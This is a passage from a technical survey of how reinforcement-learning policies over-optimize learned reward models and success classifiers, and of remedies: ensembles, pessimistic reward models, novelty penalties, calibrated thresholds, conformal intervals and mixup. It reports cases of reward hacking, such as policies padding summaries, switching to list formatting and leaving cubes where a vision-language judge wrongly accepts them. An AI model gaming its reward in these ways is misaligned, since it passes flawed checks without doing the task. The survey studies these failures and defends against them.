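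Reinforcement learning puts more optimization pressure on the reward, because the policy can move much further from where it started. The larger model's score often fell during training with single reward models, and it also fell with many ensembles that shared pretraining. With ensembles that had different pretraining, it fell only for the smallest reward models. Because the larger model had learned from the same preference data as the reward models being tested, it might share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to compare the outputs. By that measure, ensembles still did better than single models, but there was more over-optimization than the larger model's scores had shown.

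The disagreement penalty added little. The mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation performed similarly, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The penalty and the minimum did slightly better only with smaller models on the summarization task, and the minimum was worse overall. Most of the benefit came from having several different models, regardless of the rule used to combine their scores.

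McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, also got a clear benefit from plain averaging, in a setting closer to robotics. They trained a reward model on preferences between pieces of behavior while a policy learned from it, then froze the reward model and trained a new policy from scratch. This test is demanding because the new policy visits states that the original policy had learned to avoid.

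Their environment was a small grid with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained little information about the outer room. As a result, single reward models gave some outer-room states high scores by chance. Across 20 runs with a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to zero. With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Different models gave these mistakenly high scores to different states, so averaging reduced them.

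Averaging barely changed the original policies' performance, so an experiment that measured only those policies would have found no benefit. McKinney and colleagues caution that the environment is very simple and that the remedy may not work at a larger scale. In a simulated running task, they found that new policies did worse when the original policy had trained for longer between rounds of data collection. Most of the labeled behavior was then already good, so the reward model probably had too few examples of how a policy moves early in training.

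### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several behaviors that policies had picked up during training and that ensembles did not prevent. A policy trained to be a helpful assistant began writing about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and these were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the amount of text copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries in the data, and training exaggerated this preference far beyond anything they had rated. Each behavior appeared whether the policy was trained on individual ensemble members or on the full ensemble, whose members had different pretraining.

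In a third task, the closest to success detection, the reward came from a classifier that judged whether a source text supported a summary. The classifier was trained on labels for single examples, not on preferences. Ensembles helped relatively little, and giving their members different pretraining made almost no difference. All the policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward was so specific that every member gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

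They attribute the failures to how ensembles estimate uncertainty. Members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad examples, but far from the data they can all extrapolate in the same direction, as the detectors in the earlier example did at x = 5.

Afrin and Shihab worked out how much error averaging can remove. Suppose J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between the errors of two judges is ρ. The variance of the error in their mean is then

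σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J),

and the disagreement one should expect, measured as the variance of the judges' scores, is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

The two always add up to σ². Averaging removes the part of the error that shows up as disagreement and keeps the part that doesn't. For five judges, the split looks like this:

| Correlation ρ | Error left in the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
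| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.80σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.40σ² |
| 0.9 | 0.92σ² | 0.08σ² |
| 1 | σ² | 0 |

These figures help to explain why disagreement penalties add so little to averaging. When the judges' errors are independent, disagreement is high but the mean is already fairly accurate, so there is little reason to lower the reward. If the errors are strongly correlated, the mean is unreliable, but the judges hardly disagree and the penalty is small. Adding judges doesn't solve this, because at a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number would leave half of a single judge's error variance. The formulas assume that all judges are equally accurate and that none consistently scores responses to a given prompt higher than the others do. A constant difference in scores would add to the disagreement without affecting which response the mean selects.

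Afrin and Shihab then bound the quality lost to the remaining error when the ensemble picks one of K generated responses. If extreme errors are rare enough, the expected loss compared with the best candidate is at most 2√(2v log K), where v limits the spread of the error in the mean. Going from 2 to 32 candidates multiplies this bound by about 2.2. The result covers searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the judges stay calibrated throughout, and it doesn't cover a policy whose training changes the errors it encounters, as usually happens in reinforcement learning.

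In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But this figure comes from comparing the judges with another learned model instead of the truth. Afrin and Shihab prove that any noise in that model looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, so the true figure may be higher than 1.5.

A test with known answers avoids this difficulty. Five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, all written by a small language model that rarely solved the problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems. The best single judge picked a correct answer on 9 problems, and the mean of all five did so on 12. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each did so on 13, a difference from the mean that is well within chance. Ensembles reduced how much the winning score overstated quality, which makes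 their scores more trustworthy, but this barely changed which answers they selected. With so few correct answers available, the test could not have detected a modest advantage for any rule.

### Training a single reward model to be pessimistic

Since disagreement can't reveal shared errors, some researchers lower doubtful scores by other means. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for outputs that a reward model likes and train it to like them less. Their method starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats the following steps:

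1. Have a language model write 64 responses to a prompt, and select the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. Have a fixed reference policy write another response to the same prompt.
3. Adjust the reward model to reduce the first response's lead over the second, while still predicting the human preferences in the original data.

The preference data limits how far scores can fall. Lowering the scores of the kinds of responses people clearly preferred increases the prediction loss, but scores can drop freely for kinds of responses the data provides no information about. The procedure resembles VICE but is gentler, since it only reduces the winning response's lead, and human preference data limits that reduction.

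Xu and colleagues tested it on the Reddit summaries with models of about one billion parameters. They measured the win rate, which is how often another language model judged the results better than summaries written by people. With best-of-64 selection, the win rate was 32.0% for the ordinary reward model and 39.2% for the pessimistic one. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

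| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, the policy exploited the ordinary reward model so thoroughly that its summaries almost never won. The pessimistic model prevented this, but the win rate was only 0.6 points higher than the 40.2% that the ordinary model reached with a KL penalty. The benefit was larger in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic model without a KL penalty scored 98.3 and the ordinary model with one scored 91.8. The model that measured tone had also labeled the training data, so its score was the true reward for that task.

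The method provably yields a policy that does about as well as any best-of-n policy the data covers, provided that some reward model in the family being trained is exactly right. This guarantee means little if the data covers no good policy. The experiments also don't show how well the model would withstand a policy that searches far more than 64 samples per prompt, though the reinforcement learning runs are encouraging.

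### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity directly, so they need only one reward model. They take the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for a response and train a small second network to predict them. The second network learns only from typical responses. On these its predictions become accurate, while on unusual responses they tend to be poor. The score is

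reward − λ · (squared prediction error).

Here the prediction error is a penalty, though roboticists and game researchers have long used the same kind of error as a bonus to draw a policy toward states it hasn't explored.

The experiments used best-of-n selection with up to 512 answers from a language model with 3 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then also tested it on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The figures are percentages of correct answers. The best figure for each method is its highest score across the different numbers of samples.

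| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 samples | MATH-500, 512 samples | BBH-Hard, 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked and then dropped by almost 8 points as the number of candidate answers grew. The penalty prevented most of that drop. This is stronger evidence than a win rate judged by another model, because GSM8K answers can be checked independently against the correct ones.

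On the two harder sets, however, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked better than combining familiarity with the reward. The reward model was unreliable on those sets, and the penalty only partly made up for it. Some of the improvement from familiarity may also come from favoring answers in the expected format, which has little to do with uncertainty. In an example from the paper, the reward model gave its highest score to a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, while the penalty favored a short, correct one that followed it.

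Accuracy depended heavily on what the second network predicted. It never exceeded 74.9% with 512 samples when the target was the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own inner layer. Larger predictors that fitted the inner layer more closely did slightly worse than small ones, probably because they also predicted its values well for unusual responses and so failed to flag them.

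A novelty penalty can catch an error that every member of an ensemble would share if the output looks unusual, but not a familiar-looking failure, such as a robot opening the wrong drawer. Yu and colleagues used the penalized score only to select among answers from a fixed language model, and a policy trained on that score could learn to produce wrong answers that the second network predicts well.

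### When caution comes before training on the reward

Pessimism can also come earlier, by keeping a policy close to known behavior before it trains on a learned reward. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this can make later exploitation worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter language model directly on preference data, using three strengths of a setting that ties it to its original behavior. They then trained each version further on the mean score of three reward models and checked its answers to GSM8K problems.

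Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the learned reward exceeded accuracy, with both measured relative to their starting values. It was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. If this held generally, the common advice to start from a cautious policy would be wrong.

The evidence is weak, though. Three values would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The learned reward was behind accuracy for most of training, and the measure excludes those periods. In the least conservative run, the difference swung to about −3 million, which suggests one of the starting values was close to zero and the measure is unstable. The more conservative versions also trained under a stronger penalty in the second stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

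The proposed explanation also fits the results poorly. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes outputs less varied and pushes them outside the reward models' training data, where exploitation is easier. But the three versions' outputs were almost equally varied before the second stage, and the most conservative version's responses were slightly closer to the training data. Their proof that stronger conservatism reduces variety derives the opposite. The reward models did disagree somewhat more about the conservative versions' outputs, which fits the explanation. Training on the ensemble's mean did nothing to discourage outputs the reward models disagreed about, and the experiment doesn't show whether a disagreement penalty would have helped.

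### The price of extra models and withheld reward

An ensemble of five reward models requires five training runs and five evaluations of every output. The more effective kind, whose members are pretrained separately, also requires five pretraining runs. This is practical for small models but not for the large vision-language models that now judge robot videos. Hahami and colleagues describe alternatives that need less compute, such as training several final layers on one shared network or computing the uncertainty of a single final layer mathematically. Both give up the differences in pretraining that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. The novelty penalty needs one small extra network and roughly doubles the compute needed for scoring. The pessimistic reward model takes no more compute to use than an ordinary one, but training it requires generating 64 responses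 per prompt.

All these methods also withhold reward from some good outputs. In the example with five classifiers, the state may be a real success that one classifier fails to recognize, but the effective reward is still 0.36. If the policy is rewarded only for scores above 88%, even the plain mean of 0.79 is too low. Calibration would help, because a penalty should reflect how often similar scores are wrong. Conformal reward models, which set their margins using errors on held-out examples, are meant to measure this more directly than the spread of five scores does.

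The experiments of Xu and colleagues suggest how much performance can be lost by discouraging outputs that are good but new. Their best summarization policy had a KL divergence from the starting policy about twelve times that of the policy trained on the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Adding that penalty to the pessimistic reward kept the policy close to its starting point but lowered its win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, below that of the ordinary reward with the same penalty.

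## Stricter thresholds and calibrated confidence: from few-shot goal classifiers to vision-language judges

A disagreement penalty requires several models. With a single classifier, the simplest precaution is to reward only scores above a threshold, as Vecerik and colleagues did with their 88% rule. The threshold is hard to choose because a score of 90% can mean different things for different classifiers, tasks and policies.

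### A threshold borrowed from other tasks

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, wanted to give a robot a new goal using five images of success and no images of failure. A classifier trained only on those five images could score everything as a success and still have no training error. They therefore trained it first on many other tasks, for which they had examples of both. This is called meta-learning. Training looks for starting weights θ such that one step of gradient descent on a few successes,

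θ′ = θ − α · (gradient of the loss on those successes),

gives a classifier that also recognizes the same task's failures. Here α is the step size. What the classifier knows about failure on a new task comes from the earlier tasks, where it can learn, for example, that the relative positions of objects matter and the position of the robot's arm does not.

Xie and colleagues found that the raw probability worked reasonably well as a reward but was not always well calibrated. They therefore set the reward to zero when the probability was below a threshold and to the probability itself when it was above. They chose the threshold by cross-validation on separate validation tasks.

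This assumes that the classifier is overconfident to about the same degree on the new task as on the validation tasks. A new task whose failures look more like successes would need a higher threshold, and there is no way to tell that from five images of success. The rule also keeps the order of scores above the threshold, so a false positive scored at 99% still gets more reward than a real success scored at 92%.

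### Counting only a confident yes

Many robot systems now use a general vision-language model as the success classifier. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one to select training data for a robot arm that stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles. They ran the policy on the real robot 50 times per task and used the recordings to improve a video model that predicts what the cameras would see after each action. They then used the video model to simulate 500 attempts per task. A vision-language judge with 4 billion parameters classified each simulated attempt from 16 frames, and they trained the policy to imitate the attempts the judge accepted.

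Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on their own success labels, but its direct yes-or-no answers still accepted many failures. On 40 attempts that they labeled by hand, the results were:

| | Judge answered yes | Judge answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

The judge accepted 44% of the failures, and about a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only when the judge's probability for "yes" exceeded 0.8. They report that this substantially reduced false positives. If the judge's direct answer is "yes" whenever that is the more likely word, the stricter rule can't recover any of the seven missed successes and may lose some of the other 15, so it accepts at most 68% of the successes.

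With only 18 failures in the sample, a judge that accepted none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 15%. Average success across the five tasks rose from 46% to 87% after two rounds, compared with 75% for imitating only the successful real attempts. But the ablations varied the amount of imagined data and removed the real data without changing the threshold, so the results don't isolate the threshold's effect. The policy also copied accepted attempts for only two rounds, which gave it much less opportunity to exploit the judge than a long search for the highest score would.

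A stricter threshold also can't correct a video that wrongly shows a success. When Guo and colleagues trained the video model only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success in 11 of 20 test clips in which the real robot had failed. Adding recordings of the policy's own attempts, including failures, reduced this to 1 of 20.

### What calibration changes

A threshold of 0.8 would be easier to justify if 80% of the attempts scored at 0.8 were successes. If a false reward does k times as much harm as a correct reward does good, rewarding an attempt with success probability p is worthwhile when p > k/(1 + k), so 0.8 is the right threshold when k is 4. A classifier's score can be used as p only if it is calibrated.

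The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups held-out examples by score and compares each group's average score with its actual success rate. The error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups. Here is an invented example with 1,000 states:

| Average score | States | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 100 | 55% | 15 points |
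| 5% | 700 | 6% | 1 point |

The classifier is off by 15 points on the states that would earn a reward, but its expected calibration error is only 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.7 × 1 = 5.2 points because most of the states are easy failures. A low calibration error also doesn't make a classifier useful. One that gave every state a score of 25.7%, the overall success rate here, would have a calibration error of zero but give the policy nothing to learn from.

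Temperature scaling reduces this error after training, whereas mixup affects calibration by changing what the network learns. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out examples. Overconfident classifiers need a T above 1, which pulls all scores toward 50%.

As in the earlier one-dimensional example, this keeps the scores in the same order, so it only changes what a threshold means. For an original logit z, the new probability exceeds a threshold c exactly when

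z > T · log(c/(1 − c)).

With T = 2, a threshold of 88% requires an original logit above 4 instead of 2. Raising the threshold to 98% without scaling would have the same effect. Suppose a real success has a logit of 3 and a false positive has a logit of 5. Before scaling, both clear the 88% threshold, with scores of 95% and 99%. After scaling, their scores are 82% and 92%, so only the false positive earns a reward.

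When the reward is the probability itself, temperature scaling keeps the order of individual states but can change which policy earns more on average. Suppose one policy always reaches a logit of 2, while another reaches 6 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.88 and 0.75. With T = 4 they become 0.62 and 0.66, so the less consistent policy earns more. A high temperature makes the probability nearly proportional to the logit over this range, which again rewards policies for pursuing extreme scores.

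### What a strict detector costs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts. A lenient detector that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly accepts 5% of the failures gives on average 4.5 correct rewards and 4.75 false ones, so its rewards are right 49% of the time. A strict detector that catches 60% of the successes and accepts 0.5% of the failures gives 3 correct rewards and about 0.5 false ones, so its rewards are right 86% of the time. But learning starts more slowly with the strict detector, because the first correct reward comes after 33 attempts on average instead of 22.

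The benefit of being strict depends on how often the policy succeeds:

| Policy's success rate | Lenient detector's rewards that are right | Strict detector's rewards that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 55% |
| 5% | 49% | 86% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

A strict detector helps most when successes are rare, but that is also when missing them hurts the policy most. Once the policy succeeds half the time, the strict detector improves accuracy by only about 4 points and still discards 40% of the successes.

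These figures describe a single batch of attempts. Over repeated rounds of training, it also matters whether the detector keeps making the same errors. Suppose the detector always accepts one kind of failure and rejects all others, it misses successes at random, and each new policy reproduces exactly the mix of accepted attempts. In each round, the strict detector then keeps all failures of that kind but only 60% of the successes, so failures grow from 14% of accepted attempts in the first round to 55% in the fifth and 67% in the sixth. The lenient detector starts with a much higher share of failures but loses fewer successes per round, so its share in the sixth round is slightly lower, at 64%.

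*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that repeated errors do more damage than random ones. In its experiments, a scripted controller tried to make a simulated robot arm stack one cube on another or put a cube in a tray, with settings such as release height drawn from a probability distribution. In each round, the researchers ran 100 attempts, kept those a vision-language judge accepted, and refitted the distribution to them. For comparison, they shuffled the judge's verdicts among the real successes and, separately, among the real failures. This kept the number of each kind of error the same but removed any pattern in them.

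In the setting with the largest difference, the final policy succeeded 75.8% of the time with the judge's own verdicts and 92.8% with the shuffled ones. The judge often accepted cubes lying on the table behind the tray, and the policy kept leaving them there. The judge's own verdicts clearly led to more of the targeted failures in four of eight settings, but the other four comparisons were inconclusive. The error rates could also diverge in later rounds as the policies changed.

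Guan and colleagues also tested stricter thresholds. On a set of test images, they found the lowest threshold at which the judge accepted no more than 5% of its most frequently accepted type of failure. In seven of the eight settings, this threshold was higher than the default of 50%. The table gives the final policy's success rate, averaged over five runs. In the last column, a second camera view had to confirm every attempt accepted at 50%. The judges have 8 billion and 27 billion parameters.

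| Judge, task and camera | Stricter threshold | Success at 50% threshold | Success at stricter threshold | Success with second view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, stacking, oblique | 99.8% | 85.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| 27B, stacking, oblique | 98.4% | 87.0 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
| 27B, tray, oblique | 91.5% | 84.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 |
| 8B, tray, front | 99.3% | 75.6 | 89.2 | 94.0 |
| 8B, tray, oblique | 99.3% | 96.4 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
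| 27B, stacking, front | 96.7% | 95.2 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| 8B, stacking, front | 99.5% | 91.4 | 72.8 | 93.8 |

The stricter threshold helped in six settings but did serious harm in the last one, where it accepted only about a third of the real successes in the test images. The second view never did serious harm, but it needs another camera and another query to the judge. A threshold that works for one judge may not suit another. The 8-billion-parameter judge needed thresholds above 99% in every setting, so a cutoff of 80% would probably have been too lenient for it. It comes from the same model family as the judge in *VLAW*, though Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs.

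### When the policy outgrows the calibration data

A classifier calibrated on an early policy can become miscalibrated even if the classifier itself doesn't change. One reason is that the policy's success rate changes. In the earlier example, when the success rate rises from 5% to 50%, the share of the lenient detector's rewards that are correct rises from 49% to 95%, so probabilities calibrated at the start would later be too low.

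A change in the mix of failures can also make the probabilities too high. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift and demonstrated it with the tray task. Some attempts ended in a hover, with the gripper still holding the cube above the tray floor. From the low front camera, the gap beneath the cube is easy to see when the cube is above the rim, but the rim can hide it when the cube is lower. In a test on 40 scenes, the 27-billion-parameter judge accepted none of the 160 hovers above the rim but 148 of the 160 below it.

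They then trained the controller using only successes confirmed by the simulator. The judge scored every attempt but did not influence training, so the policy could not have learned to exploit it. They compared this controller with one that received no training and one refitted to all its attempts. The percentages are averages over 20 runs.

| | Untrained | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
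|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8 | 66.7 | 97.0 |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| Hovers below the rim | 31.3 | 45.7 | 52.6 |
| Hovers the judge accepted | 31.1 | 41.4 | 50.0 |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0 | 7.2 | 0.9 |

Training on successes made undetected hovers much rarer overall, but the judge missed a larger share of the remaining hovers, mainly because a higher proportion of them were low. Its acceptance rate at a given height hardly changed. It accepted 86% of low hovers from the untrained controller and 90% from the trained one, and about 5% of high hovers from both. Even with identical acceptance rates at each height, the change in heights alone would have raised the overall rate from 31% to about 48%.

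The original test images contained only hovers above the rim, so they did not reveal this. The judge accepted no failures of any kind in those images for this task and camera. Applying the rule for choosing a threshold would even have lowered it to 22%.

This result comes from one task with one judge, and the controller's design may have contributed to it. The refitting procedure capped the probability of releasing the cube at 98%, so some hovers were bound to remain. The controller also used the same height settings whether it released the cube or held on to it, so learning to release the cube lower made the hovers lower too. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network policy might not behave this way. Some of the shift came from refitting alone, as the middle column shows.

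Checking calibration during training therefore requires new labels for attempts by the current policy, especially the high-scoring ones. When failures become rare, a random sample may contain too few of them. In the runs trained on successes, each set of 500 attempts included only 4 to 15 hovers.

### A separate threshold for each stage of a task

A single threshold can also be too strict for one part of a task and too lenient for another. In the progress reward that Yang and colleagues built, each clip of the demonstration therefore has its own confidence threshold, because clips of distinctive movements attract higher match scores than uneventful ones. For clip j it is

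δ_j = m_j − 0.5.

Here m_j is the highest score that clip j gets when compared with the clips of the demonstration itself.

Since only new progress earns a reward, a false match can't earn much. Jumping straight to the last clip brings one reward, while working through the clips in order can bring one for each. But a false match late in the demonstration also blocks rewards for real progress up to that point. The thresholds come from one successful demonstration, so they measure how closely a good attempt should match but not how closely a failure might, and a failure that looks like the demonstration would pass.

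Yang and colleagues tested the reward on a real two-armed robot. They compared it with a 0-or-1 success reward and with Robometer, the large reward model that had difficulty with the wrong drawer. The table shows how many of 30 test attempts succeeded after 90 training attempts.

| Task | Before training | 0 or 1 reward | Robometer | Confidence-gated progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
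| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Folding a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the hand-over task, Robometer's frequent but unreliable rewards were worse than a reward given only for success. The gated reward did best on every task, and the gap was largest in shirt folding, where complete successes were rare during training. These comparisons involve entirely different reward models, though, so they can't isolate the effect of the confidence threshold.

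### Margins with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out examples to set a margin that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, applied it to reward models for language models. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the reward model to predict a series of quantiles, which are values that the true reward should fall below with a given probability, such as 10%, 20% and so on. The middle one serves as the reward.
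2. For each held-out example, find how many neighboring gaps between quantiles an interval must span to include the true reward, always using the narrowest interval with that number of gaps.
3. To cover 90% of rewards, sort these counts and take the one at position 0.9 × (N + 1), rounded up, where N is the number of held-out examples.
4. Use that count to build an interval for each new response. A wide interval means the reward is uncertain.

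With 99 held-out examples, step 3 takes the 90th smallest count. If a new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new example's count is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. This guarantees at least a 90% chance that its count is no larger than the chosen one. The proof also requires wider intervals to contain the narrower ones, which Pan and colleagues justify by assuming that the distribution of possible rewards has a single peak.

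The guarantee holds only on average, so the intervals could include the true reward for nearly all ordinary responses but almost no strange ones. A second theorem establishes close to 90% coverage for almost every individual response, but only as the held-out set grows without limit and if the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. A policy in training breaks exchangeability because it moves toward responses that the held-out data doesn't represent. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable.

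The same ranking argument can set a threshold for a success classifier. If the threshold is the highest score among N held-out failures, a new failure from the same source exceeds it with probability at most 1/(N + 1). Guaranteeing the strict detector's false-positive rate of 0.5% would take 199 labeled failures. The 18 failures in the *VLAW* sample could only guarantee a rate of about 5%. Neither guarantee would cover the low hovers in the tray task if all the held-out hovers were above the rim.

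During training, Pan and colleagues use the width of the interval to reduce an uncertain response's influence. The language model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. It then multiplies the difference by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the noise variance comes from the width of that response's interval and the signal variance is what remains of the group's spread after subtracting the average noise. Unlike a disagreement penalty, this doesn't lower the reward. An uncertain response with a high score still gets encouragement, only less of it.

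In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a reward model gives 8 to a good, short answer and 20 to a padded one, and the group's average is 9. The weighting shrinks the padded answer's advantage, but the average still includes its score of 20, so the good answer stays below average and training still discourages it.

Their main experiments tested whether narrow intervals identify accurate predictions. On each of three preference datasets, they kept the least uncertain half of the test examples and measured R², the share of the variation in true rewards that the predictions explained.

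| Method for choosing the half | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best competing method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Conformal intervals | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The intervals identified reliable predictions better than ensemble disagreement did and slightly better than the best competing method. Pan and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they ran these experiments on stored examples, with no policy searching for errors. They leave broader tests of language model training to future work.

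## Training on blended examples: mixup in VICE-RAQ

Mixup changes the classifier itself by training it on blends of its examples, whereas thresholds and temperature scaling only affect how engineers interpret its score. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique for image and speech recognition. Singh and colleagues applied it to success classifiers in 2019, mainly to give the policy a reward that was easier to learn from, and any protection against false positives was a side effect.

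### Blending a success with a failure

A training step with mixup works as follows:

1. Pick two training examples at random, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and labels y₁ and y₂. A label is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
2. Draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(α, α).
3. Blend the inputs and the labels with the same weight:

   x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

   y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

4. Train the network to predict the blended label from the blended input.

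The setting α controls how strongly examples are blended. At α = 1, all weights are equally likely. Smaller values mostly give weights near 0 or 1, so the blends look almost like the original examples, while large values give weights near one half. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, Zhang and colleagues got better accuracy with α between 0.1 and 0.4, but large values kept the network from fitting its data well.

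Suppose the first image shows a success, the second a failure, and λ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 0.9 in the success and 0.2 in the failure gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The other pixels blend in the same way, and the blend's label is 0.7. The loss on this blend is lowest, at 0.61, when the network outputs 70%. An output of 99% raises the loss to 1.39, so training on blends penalizes extreme confidence.

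If the mug is on its coaster in one image and at the edge of the table in the other, the blended image shows two faint mugs, not one mug halfway between. Mixup therefore makes the score change gradually across images that the robot's camera will never record. This doesn't guarantee that the score also rises gradually as a real mug approaches the coaster.

### Why VICE-RAQ needed a smoother score

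Singh and colleagues used mixup because a small change in the input can drastically change a neural network's output. A classifier with such a sharp boundary gives the policy about as little guidance as a reward of 0 or 1.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, successes lie at x = 1 and failures at x = −1. A blend that gives weight λ to a success lies at x = 2λ − 1 and has the label λ = (1 + x)/2, so the target rises linearly from 0 at the failures to 1 at the successes. For a classifier whose logit is a multiple of x, trained with mixup at α = 1 on equal numbers of successes and failures, the loss is lowest at a logit of about 3.5x. Without mixup, the loss keeps falling as the multiple grows. The table compares the 3.5x classifier with a steep one whose logit is 30x.

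| State x | Average label of blends | Score with logit 30x | Score with logit 3.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | almost 0% | 3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.00003% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 99.99997% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | almost 100% | 97% |
| 5 | no blends | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the probability is the reward, moving from −1 to −0.5 raises it by almost nothing under the steep classifier but by about 12 percentage points under the smoother one. Singh and colleagues used the log-probability, which would still have a slope if the classifier's logit were a steep straight line. But a deep network's logit can jump sharply between flat stretches, and the log-probability gives no guidance in those stretches either.

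VICE-RAQ combines VICE, mixup and active queries, in which the robot asks a person whether a state is a success. At fixed intervals, the robot asks about the state that the classifier has scored highest since the last query. Singh and colleagues first tried querying the states the classifier was most uncertain about, but this worked poorly. High-scoring states are more useful because they include any false positives that attract the policy.

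VICE-RAQ was tested on three simulated tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees, and lifting a tennis ball to a point 20 centimetres above the table. The classifier started with 10 success images per task. On the real robot, it started with 80, and a person answered 25 queries for the mug task, 50 for the cloth task and 75 for the book task. After 90 minutes to four hours of training, VICE-RAQ succeeded in all 10 test trials on each real task.

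### Separating mixup from the human labels

Queries without VICE reached 60% on the mug, 100% on the cloth and 0% on the book, compared with 0%, 100% and 60% for VICE without queries. Singh and colleagues present mixup as a general part of their classifier, so these differences probably come from the queries and VICE's automatic negatives, not from mixup.

In VICE-RAQ, the algorithm does nothing further when the person answers "no", because VICE already treats every visited state as a failure. When the person answers "yes", it adds the state to the success examples. The answers therefore help mainly by giving the classifier more varied successes, which also counteracts VICE's mislabeling of real successes as failures. They do less to remove false positives than in the version without VICE, where a "no" adds a negative example and can directly lower a false positive's score.

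Singh and colleagues compare training with and without mixup only in the paper's appendix, where they describe how they chose settings for the simulated tasks. They report that mixup with α = 1 greatly helped door opening and ball lifting but slightly hurt mug pushing. They give no figures and don't say which of their methods they used for the comparison. Mug pushing was also the task on which VICE succeeded in every run without human labels, so mixup and the labels both helped on the two harder tasks. Training with each combination of mixup and labels would show how much each contributed.

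The comparison also measures task performance rather than false positives, so it doesn't show whether mixup helped by making the reward easier to follow, by reducing the classifier's exploitable errors, or both. The stated reason for using mixup favors the first explanation, as does the failure of the true 0 or 1 reward in most door-opening runs.

### A robot hand without resets

*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yu et al., 2020) used mixup on a three-fingered robot hand that turned a valve and slid beads along a rod. Nobody returned the objects to a starting position between attempts. The system used VICE with 200 success images per task, which took less than an hour to collect. The blending weight was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 (equivalent to α = 1).

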